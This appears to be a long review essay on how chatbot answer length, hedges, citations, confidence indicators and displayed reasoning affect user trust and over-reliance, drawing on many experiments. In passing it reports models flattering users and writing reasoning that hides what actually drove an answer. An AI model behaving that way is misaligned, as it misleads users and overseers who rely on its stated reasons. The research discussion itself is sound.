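In *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 536. Most models' extra text consisted largely of section headings, point-by-point treatment of undisputed elements, and background that the question did not call for. The experts stated the holding and the main authorities directly. The models' long answers look thorough, and a reader could easily take the headings as evidence of careful work.

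The effect of formatting on readers' trust is still a guess, because few experiments have tested it. Friedman and colleagues note comparatively little research on features such as bullet points versus paragraphs. Lists might help readers find errors by making each claim easier to check.

### What hedges do to readers

The plainest way for an answer to signal doubt is to hedge. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews research on human communication in which hedges made arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible. However, readers trusted hedged descriptions of medical research more than unhedged ones. People may accept doubt more readily where they expect it.

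Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on hedges in chatbot answers, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in 2023. Half of these replies were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In the second group, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"). In the third, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but…"), also at random. Participants could look things up elsewhere.

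Because the questions had only two possible answers, over-reliance and under-reliance follow directly from participants' accuracy:

| Replies participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 52.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 59.9% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy overall, but the smaller improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without any AI were more accurate still, at 74.2%, as one would expect when the AI is wrong half the time. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which they rated 2.91 out of 5 for willingness to use, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant found its answers "very non-committal".

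It may seem odd that hedges scattered at random could help anyone. They made people more cautious, and caution pays when half of all answers are wrong. Comparing hedged and unhedged replies within a group also reveals a cost. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right. If the system is right on a share a of questions, the effect of such a hedge on accuracy, in percentage points, is

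15.2 × (1 − a) − 11.7 × a

The result is positive only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. At 90%, users would lose about 9 points if the system hedged every answer. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about 2 points. This is a rough extrapolation from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to hedges from an assistant they had found reliable. Still, Kim and colleagues' results don't show that an accurate chatbot should hedge more often.

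Mild hedges can make a message more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues had 304 people rate claims before and after reading replies that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed, moderately confident replies changed beliefs the most. Very confident replies strengthened or weakened people's views but led fewer people to change sides. When a reply expressed low confidence, participants were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Because the replies in the fact-checking task were always correct, moving away from them meant moving towards an error, and the study cannot show whether any tone helps people reject wrong answers.

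Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Sentence | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25 | 45 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45 | 65 |
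| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 55 | 70 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70 | 85 |
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85 | 95 |

The ratings fall in a sensible order, so hedges convey some information, but two readers can differ by 20 points on the same words. The sentence about Luce and Graham has no hedge or claim of certainty, yet readers rated it between 70 and 85. If this holds more widely, readers will take a model's plain statements to mean "fairly sure" when it hedges only its doubtful answers, whether or not it has grounds for that confidence.

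### Hedges that track errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters that hedges appear in the right place. In their puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but cannot see the AI's board. If two pieces are pink spirals and the person says "place the pink spiral", the AI may place the wrong one. The researchers used recorded moves by GPT-4.1, only 36% of which were correct, and asked 210 people in the UK to accept each move or intervene. Each person saw either one version of the AI's messages or the original messages with the board visible.

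| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

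With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Hedging only the wrong moves sharply reduced over-reliance and had little downside, but it required the researchers to know the right answers. A real product has to rely on the model's own uncertainty. Hedges based on that uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by more than 18, compared with the description alone.

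The result for the precise description is the more practical one. The description added about five words and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, with almost no loss in acceptance of right ones, because people knew which piece they had meant and could compare it with the description. A specific claim helps readers who can check it, but for others it may only add the "authoritative specificity" that Ji and colleagues found in expert personas.

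People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence signal if they quickly find out when it misled them. Li and Steyvers (2026, *Learning to Trust*) showed 200 people an AI's judgements with numerical confidence scores and told them after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy at predicting its errors rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. A chatbot that always sounds too sure might therefore do little lasting harm where users discover its mistakes quickly, such as when code fails to run.

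People learn very little about whether to trust a chatbot if they never find out which of its answers were correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot whose instructions specified which answer to argue for. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who were never told followed the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. People who ask a chatbot about history or a drug interaction usually aren't told whether its answer was correct either.

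### Why models seldom sound unsure

Models rarely express uncertainty unprompted. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle tests, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged on fewer than 1% of turns. When given the puzzle as an image, they asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, although they often chose the wrong piece. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, including one in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

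One likely cause is the training stage in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. If raters like confident, detailed answers, the model learns to write them. According to Poelitz and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that such training can penalise expressions of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesise that the same process could also teach models to be wordy, because people tend to prefer longer explanations, but their experiments did not test this. The process would resemble the way users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

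They also suggest a cause unrelated to raters. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, much as people find more to like about an option after choosing it. Their method would have encouraged this, because they told the model in the prompt which answer it had given and then asked for an explanation. Models that reason before they answer may do this less. Both causes could easily operate together, but they need different remedies. Changing how raters score doubt would address the first, and estimating confidence separately from the explanation would avoid the second.

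### Asking for hedges in a system prompt

In the earlier honey example, the instruction "Express uncertainty" was enough to make the model hedge, but such an instruction gives it no new information about where it is wrong.

Telling a model to explain why it is unsure can also lead it to produce unfounded doubts and errors. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, the question is what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. A longer version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

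A more careful prompt would ask for hedges only when the model is unsure. Kim and colleagues describe an early attempt at this with GPT-3, whose expressions of confidence were poorly calibrated, especially the most certain ones. Newer models do better when a separate prompt asks for their confidence as numbers. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average stated confidence in its moves was 55%, close to its accuracy of 53%. But its confidence only weakly distinguished correct moves from incorrect ones (AUC 0.65), and on the harder moves in the human study it did no better than chance (AUC 0.5). A model like this would hedge about as often as it should, but frequently on correct answers instead of incorrect ones.

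Information can also get lost when a model puts that confidence into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" often fail to reflect a model's internal confidence. Developers can train models to match their wording to their confidence more closely, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a method that improved this match, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Deployers who cannot retrain a model could have their software estimate its confidence and then request suitable wording, as Steyvers and colleagues did. This takes two calls to the model and works only as well as the estimate.

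None of these studies directly tested a system prompt that asks a current model to hedge when unsure. Such a test would run the same questions with and without the instruction and count hedges on right and wrong answers separately. The results so far suggest that the prompt would mostly make the model hedge more, though the hedges would be somewhat better placed on questions where the model's confidence is informative. The prompt would probably help most on simple factual questions, since GPT-4o mini's confidence on trivia had an AUC of 0.78.

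### When errors become rare

Most of these experiments used models or question sets with error rates of 40% or more, far above what people now see on ordinary factual questions. As models make fewer errors, useful hedging becomes harder.

Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would catch 57% to 68% of wrong moves but also flag 41% to 48% of right ones. At roughly those rates, an assistant that gets 980 of 1,000 answers right would hedge 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 441 of its right ones. Fewer than 3 in 100 hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 2 in 100 overall, so the hedge would be almost meaningless. With a much better signal that caught 80% of wrong answers and flagged only 5% of right ones, the assistant would hedge 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones. Readers would then have good reason to check hedged answers, although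 about three in four would be right.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of targets when the targets are rare, and argues that checking AI output can therefore cost more when the output is highly accurate. Applying this to chatbot users is an inference, since the inspectors were not reading chatbot answers, but it fits one of Jones and colleagues' results. Their participants relied heavily on a reliable chatbot from the start, rather than building up trust gradually, and became more careful only after seeing it make mistakes. Users have few chances to see mistakes when an assistant is wrong twice in a hundred answers.

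## Citations, source links and confidence scores

Many chatbots put numbered links after their claims, and some interfaces add a percentage, a label such as "High confidence" or coloured highlighting. These factuality indicators are added to the answer, whereas a hedge is part of its wording. A link lets the reader open a page and see whether it supports the claim, and a confidence score helps the reader decide which answers to check. But both can make an answer look well supported to someone who checks nothing, whether or not the answer is right.

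A linked page may also have had no influence on the answer. In the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches for documents and adds them to the model's input, so the cited page could have influenced the answer. Software can also attach links to an answer that the model wrote without them, and the result looks the same on the screen. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, one participant said a link made it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research".

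### Links that few people open

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how links and other additions affect trust in an answer. In January 2024 they collected Google Search's AI-written answers to nine queries, five on policy debates such as gun control and four on subjects such as inflation and adult vaccines. That spring, 4,927 US adults rated all nine answers. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI wrote it. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that no AI was involved. The other four groups each saw the AI answer with one addition: reference links, highlighting of certain and uncertain statements, the percentage of users who had supposedly found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how Google's system works.

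Trust was the average of five ratings (accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy) on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate question, participants said whether they would share the answer with a friend. The table shows the differences from the plain AI answer.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as ordinary search | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
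| Highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Helpfulness percentage | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Explanation of the system | −0.011 | +0.011 |

The helpfulness percentage and the explanation had no significant effect on average. But trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, although the software had picked the percentages at random. The AI label reduced willingness to share, but its effect on trust was not significant in a stricter test that reshuffled participants among the groups. The effect of links remained significant in that test, though it is under a tenth of a standard deviation.

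Li and Aral tested whether link quality mattered by replacing one link in some answers with a bad one. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. From this they concluded that links raise trust even when they are invalid. The test was mild, since the other links in the answer still worked and, in five of the seven answers used, the bad link was simply broken. In the other two, it led to an irrelevant page. An answer whose links all led nowhere might be trusted less.

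An answer that Li and Aral did not alter is a better example of misplaced trust. Google's reply on how governments fight inflation included measures that fight deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Li and Aral therefore left this topic out of their comparison of good and bad links, but it was one of three topics on which adding the links significantly raised trust.

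On average, participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made a third of a click more. They did not spend significantly longer when a link was bad.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached links to some answers that had nothing to do with the question. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, an answer came with no citations, one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed the web address when participants moved the mouse over them. For the relevant citations, the software searched Google for the text of the finished answer and attached the top results. The random ones came from other participants' questions.

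Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to provide most of the increase. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.268.

Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their published regression does not test that difference directly. It also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

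The 0.268-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain, because they looked identical to relevant ones until a participant moved the mouse over them. Participants did this in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If checking caused the whole penalty, it would have had to lower the rating of each checked answer by more than two and a half points on average, yet checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

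Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Ding and colleagues think it more likely that people check because they are already suspicious than that checking lowers their trust. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone means not monitoring them. Their data fit this explanation reasonably well, because people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less. However, those people may also have learned little from a bare web address.

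Other experiments confirm that people rarely open sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people wrote a short essay with help from a chatbot that searched the web. They clicked on sources an average of 0.32 to 0.85 times per session, depending on how the screen displayed them. They moved the mouse over source cards up to 27 times, though this would include times when the mouse crossed a large card on its way elsewhere.

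In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 94.7% of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots at least monthly said they check answers some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods they reported. This is compatible with infrequent checking, since the 94.7% could include people who check only one answer in twenty.

### Confidence as a colour, a label or a number

Confidence indicators need no click, so they could help people who never open a source. The Google experiment highlighted statements in green if a valid reference supported them and in orange if Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

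Li and Aral conclude that highlighting makes people less willing to trust an answer whether the system's confidence is high or low. The design cannot quite show that, because nobody saw an answer with only green. The size of the effects also points to the orange. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, while the average effect of highlighting was −0.157. If each version supplied about half of the ratings, the effect of the two-colour version was roughly

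−0.157 + 0.338 / 2 = +0.012

or nearly nothing. On these figures, people mostly reacted to answers in which every highlighted statement was doubtful.

Highlighting significantly reduced trust in the answers on five topics. The drop may have been sensible for inflation and vaccines, where Li and Aral had noticed errors in Google's answers. But trust also fell for tax, healthcare and climate change, where they reported no such errors. People rated whole answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they doubted only the sentences highlighted in orange.

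*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested how highlighting uncertain words affected reliance on a language model's answers among 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, the highlighting reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) adds that some participants became more confident after making bad decisions.

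Readers also disagree about what percentages and labels measure. The eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?*, all under 30, saw mock-ups of a chatbot showing "85%" confidence. Some took this as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who takes 85% to mean "verified" expects almost no wrong answers, although as a probability it would mean that about one such answer in seven is wrong.

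The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, then ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Below it was one of five indicators or nothing:

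- a small label saying high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator made little difference to their trust. The small label produced the most trust and the percentage the least, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, and ratings often did not differ from those for an answer with no indicator. In the interviews, most people had said they preferred numbers because they seemed exact.

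People rated answers marked as high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low-confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence level influenced readers as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated even low-confidence answers, some of them marked with a score of 30%, as fairly accurate.

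Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between indicators disappeared, while trust in right and wrong answers now differed by 1.9 standard deviations. A confidence score is supposed to help people guess whether an answer is right, so they no longer need it once they have been told. The small effects beforehand are more disappointing, because users often never find out which answers were correct.

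Trust fell more after participants learned that an answer was wrong if it had been shown with high confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* recommends conservative indicators partly for this reason, and one interviewee said they would "probably not use AI again" after a confident error. In the experiment, though, high-confidence answers had started with higher ratings, so part of the larger drop may only reflect their higher starting point.

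People trusted the medical answer least, whichever indicator was shown. Yet 79% of those surveyed said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, a higher share than for any other subject. The paper suggests that readers weigh indicators against the risk. A simpler possible explanation is that only the medical answer always told readers to consult a professional.

A good confidence score may still be useful. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. The indicator in the screenshot experiment didn't reflect any actual confidence, and each person saw it only once, so they couldn't learn whether it was reliable.

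### Sources and the rejection of wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, which ratings of trust cannot show. In the study, 308 Americans answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. Before answering, they saw a reply from a fictional chatbot, "Theta", which was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation written by ChatGPT, some had three links found by the AI search engine Perplexity, some had both, and some were a single sentence with neither.

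The table shows the results for each kind of reply.

| Reply | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| With explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. With sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. Few of the designs in the earlier experiments reduced both kinds of mistake.

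Links reduced over-reliance most, by 10 percentage points, when the reply had no explanation. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the drop from 82.8% to 76.9% in replies with explanations better reflects the effect of links in practice. Removing the explanation and keeping the links would reduce over-reliance further but increase under-reliance. By the same figures, the reduction would outweigh the increase only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

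Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. People opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. Those who clicked also did better when Theta was right (81.7% compared with 74.8%). People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people click more.

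Even among participants who opened a source, 63% accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that all of the sources were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. They warn that junk or broken links would presumably not help and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. They also cite a 2023 audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, which found that AI search engines often made statements their citations did not support. Products have changed since then, but the benefit in this experiment depends on links as good as the ones participants saw.

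Contradictions within an answer also made some people suspicious. In the reply about Brazil, Theta answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with those three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

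The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text for three particular questions, which may have been easier to doubt anyway. If the effect is real, models that write more coherently will give readers fewer such clues, so the errors that remain may be harder to catch. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

### Making the evidence easier to check

If sources help mainly when people use them, making them easier to use should help. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* wanted sources to open within the conversation and show the relevant excerpt, so that they would not have to search a whole page for one sentence. Some had followed a chatbot's links to websites that did not exist.

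He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four layouts with 372 participants, who used a chatbot to write an argumentative essay on a policy question. All four layouts showed the same details for each source:

| Layout | Where the source details appear |
|---|---|
| Collapsible | In a list that opens when the user clicks a button |
| Hover card | In a small window when the mouse is over a citation |
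| Footer | In a list that is always visible under the reply |
| Sidebar | Beside the text, level with the citation |

The layout had no significant effect on trust, on how transparent the system seemed or on people's confidence, but it did change how often they opened sources to read them. People did this most with the collapsible list, which hid the details behind a button. They opened sources 4.5 times on average, compared with 1.2 times for those with hover cards. The preview in the hover card may have satisfied people's curiosity.

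A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, including how well the writer combined sources and judged evidence. With no citations, the sidebar was estimated to lower the overall score by 0.36 points, but each citation the chatbot gave offset this by about 0.02 points. On these rounded figures, the sidebar would begin to help at around 18 citations, and participants saw 26 on average. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar keeps track of evidence that readers would otherwise have to remember, but only divides their attention when there are few sources. They tested many outcomes, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The task also required participants to cite at least four sources, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

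In the experiment with 394 people, participants' agreement with the claim they were writing about shifted more with the sidebar than with a chatbot that showed no sources. The sidebar had no significant main effect on rated credibility. Visible sources might therefore persuade people without making them report more trust. The topics were policy questions, such as universal healthcare, so the result cannot show whether anyone's views became more accurate.

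*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is designed to do more of the checking for the reader. An ordinary citation points to a whole paper, which may contain hundreds of claims. PaperTrail splits both the papers and the chatbot's answer into single claims, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the papers, and matches the two sets. It then shows which statements in the answer have support in the papers, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

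Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one editing task and an interface with ordinary citations for another. In each task, they questioned a chatbot about scientific papers and then revised a text that a model had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their confidence in the revised text and their reliance on the model did not change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much people edited the text, counting the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited version and adjusting for length.

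Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this gap between trust and behaviour to a lack of time and mental effort. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found it cluttered the screen, and accepting the model's text spared them a tiring task.

The measure of reliance may also have missed some improvement. Changing "increases" to "decreases" takes two character substitutions and can reverse a finding, while rewriting a correct paragraph in one's own style takes hundreds. A researcher who used PaperTrail to fix the only serious error in a text would therefore score as relying almost completely on that text. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

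### Why the results differ

How often people open sources accounts for much of the disagreement. Let q be the share of wrong answers for which the reader opens a source. Then

over-reliance = q × (acceptance after opening) + (1 − q) × (acceptance without opening)

Whether source links reduce over-reliance depends on how often readers open them. In a hypothetical example, people accept 75% of wrong answers when there are no links. Adding links raises this to 80% when readers don't open them, because the answer looks better supported, and lowers it to 50% when they do. Over-reliance is then 77% if readers open sources for 10% of wrong answers and about 72% if they open them for 26%. Links reduce over-reliance only if readers open them for more than one in six wrong answers. The acceptance percentages are invented, but the 10% and 26% opening rates are close to those that Ding and colleagues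 and Kim and colleagues observed.

In the second experiment, however, people who saw links but didn't open them rejected slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no links. Perhaps the links reminded them that the answer could be checked, or perhaps they opened links only for the questions they were unsure of and already knew more about the others.

People's willingness to open a source also depends on the situation. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud clicked on sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 39% of people said they double-check when the subject is important. None of these experiments varied the stakes, though, and a wrong answer had only minor consequences for participants. People looking up the dose of a medicine might open more links than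 these participants did, or they might ask a pharmacist instead.

For everyday questions, ignoring the links may be reasonable. Participants who clicked took about a minute longer per question. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and clicking makes users 13 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer, as the raw comparison suggests, a user would have to spend nearly seven hours checking the sources for about 390 answers to catch one extra error. Clicking might also reassure people about right answers they would otherwise have rejected, but that is still a lot of time to spend on everyday questions, such as those about house plants.

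The apparent effect of links also depends on what a study measures. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. The links also made people more confident in their own final answers, but their agreement with the wrong answer fell from 78% to 68%. From the ratings alone, Kim and colleagues would have concluded that links make people more gullible. With PaperTrail, trust was lower, but reliance did not measurably change. The small rise in trust that Li and Aral found therefore does not show that people with links would act on more wrong answers, particularly as they did not separate ratings of right answers from ratings of wrong ones.

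## Displayed reasoning, reply speed, voices and avatars

Besides sources and confidence scores, an interface can show what looks like the model's reasoning. Its design also determines how fast the reply appears, whether it comes as a conversation or a chart, and whether a voice or avatar presents it. A designer can change all of these without changing a word of the answer, but readers may still take them as signs of its quality.

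### What displayed reasoning leaves out

Many current models write intermediate text before they answer. Developers adopted the technique because it made models more accurate on hard problems, and users have since come to read the text as an explanation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace, the text the model produces before its answer, from the representation, the form in which the user sees it.

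The reasoning shown to users can differ a great deal from the model's full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Screenshots in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) show a summary in several steps in Claude and one with brief explanations in ChatGPT. A summary can leave out a false start or a doubt that would have made a reader more careful.

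Even the full trace leaves out most of the model's computation. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' step-by-step explanations did not match the factors that determined their answers. A model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint.

Readers are also poor at judging which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. Someone who spots a dubious step therefore has little idea whether the answer depends on it.

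### Right, wrong and absent reasoning

The displayed reasoning could still help people judge answers, whether or not it reflects how the model computed them. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this with 68 people who checked simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each person saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound in three, and the researchers had planted a factual or logical flaw in the other three. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither. Participants then accepted or rejected each answer and rated their trust.

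| Reasoning shown | Trust in the answer (1–5) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed | 3.81 | 86% |
| Ends with certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| Ends with neither | 3.97 | 91% |
| Ends with hesitation | 3.75 | 84% |

(The first two rows and the last three divide the same answers in different ways.)

People responded to flaws in the reasoning, but that may not have helped them. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, both versions correctly conclude that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed one first places it in California. If the other questions worked the same way, the flaws increased under-reliance by leading people to reject 14% of right answers instead of 6%. One participant was wary because the answer "seemed more right" but the reasoning contradicted it.

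The closing sentence had an even larger effect, although it was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Acceptance was 12 points higher when the sentence was "I am confident in my reasoning" than when it admitted doubt. Hedges placed at random pose the same problem, except that they describe the answer rather than the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it with the answer, some after a short delay, and some only if they pressed a button. Trust and acceptance did not differ significantly between these groups, but each group had only about 23 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

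Every participant in that experiment could see some reasoning. Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with five groups of 25 people, one of which saw no reasoning. They showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement.

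| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. Only the argument written afterwards raised acceptance of both, as explanations did in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. These results differ from the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

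Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, which they describe as the only version that improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones. In their own figures, the summary also improved both, by smaller margins. All of these differences are uncertain, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people and the main results are reported without significance tests. Chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap between two groups, so the 15-point gain from the full trace is more likely to be real than the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments.

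The best version also depends on how often the model is right. When half the answers were wrong, people made correct judgements 60.4% of the time with either the full trace or the two-sided arguments. If the same acceptance rates held for an assistant that gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, people would make about 744 correct decisions with the full trace and 674 with the two-sided arguments, because nearly all the mistakes would come from rejecting right answers. People would surely accept more answers from such an assistant, so these totals are not predictions. They show only that presenting an argument against every answer does more harm when few answers are wrong.

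Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer. They said the explanation helped them understand this for 83% of the arguments written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model had written the arguments, and they had played no part in producing the answers.

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not. A calculation from the published percentages puts accuracy at about 55% for answers with traces people found helpful and about 44% for the others. People therefore treated a trace's apparent helpfulness as a much stronger sign of a correct answer than it was.

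### The flaws that readers miss

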